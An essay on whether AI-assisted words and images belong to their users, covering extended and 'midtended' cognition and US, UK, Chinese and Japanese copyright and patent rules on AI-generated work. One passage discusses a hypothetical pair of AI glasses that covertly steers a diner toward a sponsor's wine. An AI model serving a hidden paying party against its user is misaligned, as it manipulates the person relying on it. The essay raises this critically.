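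Hernández-Orallo and Vold also note that companies could exploit the idea. Where the law forbids an autonomous system or requires human supervision, a company could put a person in charge of the same software and call her an extended human. She would then plausibly be responsible for its mistakes. A hospital might do this with a doctor and a diagnostic program, even if the program makes nearly all the diagnoses.

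Smart and colleagues raise a related problem about which party is extending which. They ask whether Digital Andy, the language model, has an extended mind of its own, with Clark's writings as its notebook. They conclude that it probably doesn't, mainly because Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas an app looks up the passages for Digital Andy. The app also receives the question and delivers the answer, so one could just as well say that the model extends the app. (The authors don't all agree on how much this matters, and newer models can decide for themselves when to look something up.)

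The same test applies to people. When Nadia asks her assistant for a synonym, she starts the process and the word comes back to her. Suppose a delivery company's AI agent plans routes all night and sends her a photo whenever it can't read a label. She types the address and the agent carries on. By the reasoning Smart and colleagues apply to the app, Nadia would be part of the agent's extended system.

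### Help with an unfinished intention

In all these cases, the person knows what she wants before the machine helps. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) considers cases where she doesn't. In its opening example, someone tells colleagues that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. AI could increasingly make such suggestions.

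They call this *midtended* cognition, because it falls between what a person intends from within and what she extends into her surroundings. It occurs when an AI system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and she still feels to some degree like its author. Accepting suggestions word by word counts, but ordering a picture from an image generator and waiting for the result doesn't, because that is more like a conversation.

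Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think older theories of the extended mind overlook this because their standard examples are objects, such as notebooks, that stay as the user left them. Even when a potter discovers the shape of a pot by working the clay, only the potter acts with a purpose. With generative AI, they write, the clay begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

This is a problem for both the capability view and the gap-filling view, since each assumes that the search has an objective to meet. It also makes the two substitutions harder to apply. If the speaker had no exact word in mind, nobody can hold the objective fixed, change the assistant, and check whether the new word still fits. A different assistant might have offered "dense" or "pretentious", and the speaker might have accepted either, sincerely believing it was the word they were looking for.

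Accepting a suggestion is also weak evidence that it matches what the person would have said. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people may adopt a suggestion because it is close to their own thinking, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse.

They imagine a diner wearing AI glasses who is ordering wine to go with fish. As she hesitates over "a fresh white wine, like...", the glasses whisper the name of a brand. She has tried that wine before and might have picked it herself if she had noticed it, but the same could be true of two other wines on the list. The brand has paid for the recommendation.

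### The brain fills gaps too

The best argument for the capability view doesn't depend on where the mind ends. Suppose Nadia gives a speech at her father's seventieth birthday and wants to say that he always noticed when one of his children was in trouble. She says he was like an old dog who hears the car before anyone else does. She hadn't planned the comparison or considered any others. Her brain supplied it, as people's brains supply most of the words they say, and nobody would conclude that someone else thought of it.

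Clark and Chalmers point out that remembering, speaking and learning a skill all rely on processes outside consciousness. Even on Bratman's account, in which people settle the details of their plans as they go, many details never become intentions. Something can therefore be a person's own even though no intention of hers specified it. If Nadia's assistant compares her father to a lighthouse, the fact that she didn't specify the comparison isn't enough to make it someone else's.

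That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the lighthouse is hers. The gap-filling view still has to explain why the dog is tied to Nadia and the lighthouse isn't. Location is a poor explanation, because some things that come from a person's brain are not fully her own either. If a man with Tourette's syndrome shouts an insult as a tic, people who know about his condition don't take it as his opinion.

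Shared history is a better explanation, but it can't be enough on its own. The dog came to mind because Nadia grew up with her father and had a dog that did that. The lighthouse came from a model trained on what strangers wrote, and it may be a stock answer, like the river in metaphors about time. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would see the output as more authentic if the assistant had adapted to everything Nadia had written and read. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, Clark likewise expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalized AI. However, Nadia's brother has the same father and remembers the same dog, and a line he writes for her speech is still his.

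Correction over time also ties Nadia to what comes to her mind. When she says something clumsy, she notices, rephrases it, and is a little less likely to say it again. Decades of this have shaped what occurs to her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe writing as two loops, one that produces text and another in which the writer reads it back and decides whether it is what she meant. The writer used to do both. When an assistant writes the draft, Nadia still does the second if she reads it carefully. She can also tell the assistant to avoid lighthouses, and it may retain the instruction. But that removes one comparison without changing the tendencies that produced it, and the shopping agents kept their position bias even when told to ignore position. The next update could also undo what she has taught it.

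The third tie is that a person's unplanned choices usually reflect the same concerns as her planned ones. Suppose Nadia's uncle drowned at sea. Comparing her father to a lighthouse at his birthday probably wouldn't occur to her, so she wouldn't have to decide against it. The assistant has no reason to avoid the comparison unless she has told it about her uncle. If she has, it might avoid the comparison as reliably as she would, and there would then be a much stronger case for calling its choice hers.

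This tie probably matters most, because an assistant can have the other two and still serve someone else. Imagine two pairs of AI glasses that have equally good information about a diner, accept her corrections and recommend the same wine. One recommends it because she liked it last summer, and the other because the producer paid. If she stopped liking the wine, the first pair would suggest another, while the second would keep recommending it until the payments stopped. She can't tell from a single dinner which pair she has. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo warn that a model could be tuned both to a user's whole history and to its developer's goals, and that the user couldn't know this without an open system and trustworthy auditors.

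A defender of the capability view can fairly reply that people's brains don't always serve their concerns either. People reach for cigarettes they have sworn off and repeat prejudices they reject. Such lapses still belong to Nadia more than the paid wine recommendation belongs to the diner, because they come from her own past and she can work on them. But they show that perfect agreement with its user is too strict a standard for an assistant. An assistant that had learned from Nadia over a long time, changed when she corrected it, and had no sponsor could fill gaps in her speech about as faithfully as her own habits do, though she would still need some way to find out that it had no sponsor.

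## Copyright in an image made with 624 prompts

If an assistant writes a birthday speech that says exactly what Nadia would have said, she may feel it is hers. American copyright law would still give her no rights in the assistant's sentences, because those rights depend on who produced the particular words, however well they suit her. The best-known dispute over this rule concerns a picture made with 624 prompts.

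In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which shows robed figures in a grand hall with a huge round window. He had made it with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit that followed, sets out his account of the process:

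1. He typed a prompt, and Midjourney returned four images in a grid. He did this at least 624 times.
2. He chose an image and used a "variations" feature, which produced four more in a similar style and composition.
3. He accepted one of them.
4. He enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

His prompts described the subject, tone, colors, composition and era, among other things. He refused to disclose the exact words, saying that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick.

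Allen applied to register the image without mentioning Midjourney, but the press had already covered his prize. The Copyright Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. He wanted to register the whole image, so the Office rejected his application and then both of his requests for reconsideration. He sued in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* summarizes his argument that people who use AI should get copyright just as people with cameras and cellphones do. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, but he had not ruled as of mid-2026.

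### Ideas and expression

Copyright covers expression, not ideas. Other artists may paint robed figures at an opera in space, but they may not copy how a particular painter arranged and lit them. Expression needs only a little creativity to qualify, and the effort behind it doesn't count. The Supreme Court generally treats the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

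This makes copyright a hard case for the capability view. A prompt is an objective, and its acceptable set is every image that fits it. The idea is roughly what those images have in common, and the expression is what distinguishes them. Copyright therefore mostly protects the features that the prompt leaves open and the search determines.

The government's brief gives the example of the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve images. Each showed a green ceramic pitcher resembling an owl, but the shape, the shade of green and the color of the eyes varied. Typing "frog" instead would presumably have produced frogs, so the owl follows from the prompt. But copyright can protect only the details of a particular pitcher, not the idea of an owl-shaped one, and those details changed from image to image while the prompt stayed the same.

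The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) makes the same point using a generated image of a cat. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper, surrounded by finely detailed wood. The prompt also included many instructions about lighting and focus. The image had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the detailed wood. Where the prompt gave no details, the system "filled in the gaps", choosing the cat's breed, color and pose, and giving it a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

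Gemini left out the wood that the prompt asked for, and a better model might include it. But the prompt doesn't mention the cat's color, so no model could get the color from it. The Office says that it might reach a different conclusion if technology gave users more control. Models that follow instructions more reliably would help prevent omissions like the missing wood, but users would have to supply many more details to determine features like the cat's color.

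Making the output repeatable wouldn't be enough either. Midjourney lets users fix the random seed so that the same prompt gives nearly the same image each time. The user then knows which cat will appear but still hasn't chosen its features. The Office therefore considers the degree of human control, not how predictable the result is.

### What 624 attempts add

Allen argues that he kept refining the image until it matched his conception. The Office regards repeated prompting as "re-rolling" the dice, which gives a person more images to choose from but no more control over any of them. According to the brief, the record contains no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. Each time, he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

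At four images each, 624 prompts produce 2,496 images, and picking one of those supplies about 11 bits of information. If Allen had picked one of four images in each round, and the next round had started from that choice, he would have supplied two bits each time, or 1,248 in all. The variations feature does build on an earlier choice, but Allen described it as a step near the end.

Allen remembered his earlier attempts even if Midjourney didn't retain them, a point in his favor that the brief omits. He could see what each prompt produced and change the next one. Someone who learns which words produce a golden light gains some real control over the light. "Re-rolling" better describes typing the same prompt again than revising it.

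But that control extends only to what the prompts described. Allen never claimed to have specified how many people appear, what colors their dresses are, or where the light sources are. If he didn't specify these details, he could only wait for an image in which he liked them. One way to test his control would be to run his final prompt many more times and see which features recur, but nobody else can do that without the prompt.

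A high score on this test still wouldn't prove that he was the author. As with metaphors about time, a feature can recur because the model tends to produce it. If every opera house Midjourney generates has a round window, his images will have one whether or not he asked for it.

### The commissioned artist

In 1965, the head of the Copyright Office asked whether a computer was merely an "assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the work. The *Final Report* of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works quotes the question, and the Office still uses it.

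The Copyright Office compares Midjourney prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one is not the author of the painting. Courts have used the same reasoning to deny authorship to a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do but took no part in the coding, and to a builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

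But a person can be an author without doing the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man gathered a set of maps and directed a printer in detail as the printer combined them. The appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer had only to transcribe what he had already worked out. The transcription must be "rote or mechanical." Much like a calculator or a correct compiler, the printer had no choices left to make that mattered to the customer. Midjourney is closer to the programmers, because it can turn one short prompt into twelve different owls.

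If Allen isn't the author of what Midjourney generated, the image has no author and anyone may copy it, whereas a painting commissioned by a collector still has the painter as its author. The Copyright Office also notes that a person who hires an artist can oversee and understand the artist's work in a way that a Midjourney user cannot, which makes the user's claim to authorship weaker than the collector's.

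The same software can be a tool for one feature of a result and more like a hired artist for another. When the Ninth Circuit readily called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, it was deciding who had entered Amazon's store, which the shopper's request determined. Allen's prompts didn't determine how the dresses in his image looked, so comparing Midjourney to an artist in that respect doesn't conflict with the court's description.

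### The comparison with photography

Allen's best precedent is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1884. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a company that copied the picture argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

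The government accepts that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship, but replies that nothing in Allen's description amounts to posing a subject or arranging a costume. Asking for a "tone" is closer to telling Sarony to make Wilde look thoughtful.

But most photographs take much less work than Sarony's. A tourist can think for a second, tap a phone screen and get a copyright in the photo, even though the phone sets the focus and exposure. It seems unfair to give an image made with 624 prompts less protection than that photo.

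If the tourist had stood in the same place at the same moment with a different phone, she would have taken nearly the same picture, and if she had stepped to the left, the picture would have changed to match. The framing therefore follows from her choice, however little thought she gave it. But if Allen had typed his final prompt into a different generator, or into Midjourney a second time, he would probably have got a picture with different people in different places.

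A defender of Allen could say that a tourist who photographs a cathedral didn't make the cathedral, either. Courts already take this into account when they decide what a photograph's copyright covers. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, the court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church didn't cover the pose, their clothes, the things they carried, or the church against a blue sky, because the photographer had found those things rather than created them. So even if Midjourney were exactly like a camera, Allen would own only the features he had determined, which is less than he claims.

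### Jackson Pollock and a clap of thunder

Chance also plays a part in human art. *Red Teaming AI Copyright With Art* (Boucher, 2025) discusses the Copyright Office's reply to Boucher's submission about Jackson Pollock, who splattered paint without controlling exactly where it landed. The Office said that Pollock chose the colors, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. Chance determined the exact edge of a splash, whereas in Midjourney's images it can determine the subject's pose, the background and the composition.

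An article in the National Law Review says the Office's conclusion may be "hard to swallow" because many artists turn small random acts into parts of a picture. Artists do work this way, but it matters that the random acts are small, since a painter who keeps an accidental drip has already made the painting around it.

Allen also argues that he may adopt a result he didn't plan. He relies on a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, in which the court said that an engraver's bad eyesight, or a jolt from a clap of thunder, might produce a new variation. The engraver could then "adopt it as his and copyright it". The government answers that the slip came from the engraver's own hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt something Midjourney produced.

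The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* compares adoption of this kind to claiming copyright in a work that one has found. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the Copyright Office a similar example. A man wants a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, and finds one in a gallery. It fits his idea perfectly, but he isn't its author. Allen concedes in his motion that picking out a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

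The gallery example is a little unfair to Allen, because the elephant was already on the wall, whereas his image wouldn't have existed without him. He revised his prompts until he got it and knowingly accepted it. He fully endorsed the image, but under American copyright law that isn't enough to make him its author. Ratifying a picture doesn't make it a person's own work, even though Helen could ratify a booking that Omar had no authority to make.

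The difference makes sense because a booking binds only the people involved, while a copyright restricts everyone else. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whose work the Copyright Office cites, argue that if people could become authors by adopting works they had no part in making, they would in effect gain rights in ideas. Someone could ask for ten thousand owl-shaped pitchers, approve all of them, and leave little room for a potter who wanted to make one by hand.

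### What the Copyright Office does protect

The Office has registered thousands of works made partly with AI. One way to qualify is to give the system something already expressive. For *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with rose stems and four leaves, and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The Office registered the outline of the mask, the positions of the features and the arrangement of the leaves, which all carried over from the drawing, but excluded the realistic shading and three-dimensional lips. It refused to register a photograph that an AI system had repainted in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the applicant's photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

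Another way is to arrange AI-generated material. Kashtanova also made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, using what they called "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office protected the text and the arrangement of words and images on the pages, but not the images.

People can also edit the output. Midjourney lets users mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part, for example to turn a trail through a meadow into a stream. The Office says that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a person control where individual elements go. On January 30, 2025, the day after it published its report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image by Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke. Keirsey had regenerated selected parts of the picture about 35 times. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

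The law professor Edward Lee, who filed a brief supporting Allen, welcomes this approach in *Copyright Office report on authorship AI pdf* (2025), a post on his blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. But he doesn't think selecting and editing can be separated from iterative prompting. He has a point, because Keirsey also typed prompts and chose among the results. The main difference is that each of Keirsey's 35 choices stayed in the picture while he made the next one, so together they form an arrangement. Allen kept nothing from the images he rejected except what he had learned from them.

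The Copyright Office says that using AI as an aid, for example to remove an unwanted object from a scene, doesn't affect copyright. But if a photographer deletes a trash can from a picture of a street, the software has to invent the stretch of wall behind it. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* points out that the Office never explains why the software's choice of what to put there is less expressive than any other choice it makes. The most plausible explanation is that the wall is a small part of a picture the photographer otherwise determined. If so, AI that aids human creativity differs only in degree from AI that replaces it.

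Allen's case may not settle much about the image generators people use now. The government notes in a footnote to its brief that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that can edit an image in response to plain English. With such a model, Allen could have asked for a red dress on the middle figure and no other changes. If that worked, the dress would follow from his instruction and remain through later edits. Fifty such requests could give him a claim much like Keirsey's.

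Other developments could reduce a user's control. Some systems rewrite a prompt and add details before generating the image, so a user who types "a cat by a window" may get a picture based on 80 words she never saw.

### Authors who didn't make the work

People often confuse Allen's lawsuit with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, partly because the same lawyer represents both men. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that a human being must author a work "in the first instance". It noted, among other things, that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse or children.

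The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. That leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices agree with it. It also doesn't decide Allen's case, because Allen says he is the author. Thaler had said that no human was, so the court that ruled against him didn't have to decide how much a human must contribute.

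Thaler also relied on the rule about *works made for hire*, under which American law names authors who made nothing. If Omar designs a poster as part of his job, the charity "is considered the author", even if nobody else there has seen it. A freelance designer normally keeps the copyright, because a commissioned work counts as made for hire only if it falls into one of a few categories, such as translations and parts of films, and both sides sign an agreement saying so.

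The leading case began when a charity for homeless people hired the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a sculpture of a homeless family. The charity had the idea and gave him detailed suggestions. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that Reid was an independent contractor, so the sculpture was not a work made for hire. The Court applied the same kind of test that decides whether Helen's charity must pay for a worker's traffic accident.

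The rule didn't help Thaler, because a human must make the work before an employer can count as its author, and an AI system can't sign an agreement. The word "considered" shows that Congress knew the employer hadn't made the poster. Congress called the employer the author because that was a convenient way to settle who owns it.

A legislature could do the same for images with no human author, as Britain did in 1988 for works "generated by computer". Its law treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protects the work for 50 years. Hong Kong and New Zealand have similar rules. Such a rule avoids having to decide whether Allen's prompts determined the dresses, but raises the question of who made the arrangements. Allen did, in one sense, but so did the company that built Midjourney and trained its model.

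British officials reviewed the rule in 2022 and couldn't tell whether removing it would help or harm innovation. The government has since proposed repealing it, which would bring Britain closer to the American position, in which some images have no copyright owner.

### Prompts in Chinese and Japanese law

China has no special rule for computer-generated works, but its courts have been more generous to people who write prompts. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man who had used more than 150 prompts, followed by adjustments, to make an image with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. The court held that he was the image's author because it reflected his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression.

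In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a copyright claim over AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, whose creator couldn't reproduce them or provide adequate records of how they had developed. Allen keeps his prompts secret, so he might have trouble there too.

Japanese guidelines from 2024 call for a case-by-case decision based on the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs, and any later human changes. South Korea's guidance is closer to the American approach and extends copyright only to the parts of an AI image that a person has changed.

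A long history of prompts can show that a person thought creatively about an image, which was important to the Beijing court. The US Copyright Office, however, requires the creative thought to account for the features that appear in the image. Allen may well have thought harder about his opera house than the Beijing claimant did about his picture, but the Copyright Office could accept that without changing its decision.

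### Inventors who use AI

The US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of November 2025 likens AI systems to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases, whereas the Copyright Office likens them to a hired painter. Under the patent guidance, an AI system may generate ideas but remains a tool of the person who claims the invention.

This is partly because patents and copyrights protect different things. In patent law, the inventor is the person who *conceives* the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working thing. An engineer with a complete idea for a valve is its inventor, and a machinist who makes every part to the engineer's design has no claim. In copyright, the author is the person who gives an idea a particular form, so a collector who only has an idea for a painting is not its author.

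The patent office's comparison works well when a person already has that complete idea. Suppose a chemist, Priya, works out the formula for a coating that keeps ice off power lines and uses AI as a kind of measuring instrument, to predict how thick the coating should be. But if she asks the AI for such a coating and it returns the formula, she has only stated a goal. She hasn't conceived the formula, even if the AI is called laboratory equipment.

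Patent law may be more favorable than copyright law to someone who finds a result by searching. A chemist who tests 10,000 compounds and recognizes the one that works can be its inventor, even if she had no idea beforehand which it would be. Under the patent statute, how someone arrives at an invention doesn't count against its patentability. Allen looked through about 2,500 images and recognized the one he wanted, but under copyright law this doesn't make him the image's author.

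The chemist's recognition does add something, because her test shows that the compound works, which nobody knew before. But if the AI picked a single formula and correctly predicted that it would work, Priya's test only confirms what the search had found. Her claim is then much weaker than that of a chemist who did the screening herself.

The guidance also makes partial contributions harder to deal with. The February 2024 version asked whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention, a test borrowed from cases where people invent something together. The 2025 guidance withdrew that version and keeps the test only for cases with more than one human. If Priya and a colleague each supply half of an idea, they are joint inventors, but if an AI supplies the other half, the law doesn't count it as a joint inventor, and it is unclear whether Priya's half of the conception is enough.

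The patent office may rarely have to decide this. It normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so it has little reason to ask Priya who thought of the formula. The Copyright Office, by contrast, had read about Allen in the news and asked for his prompts.
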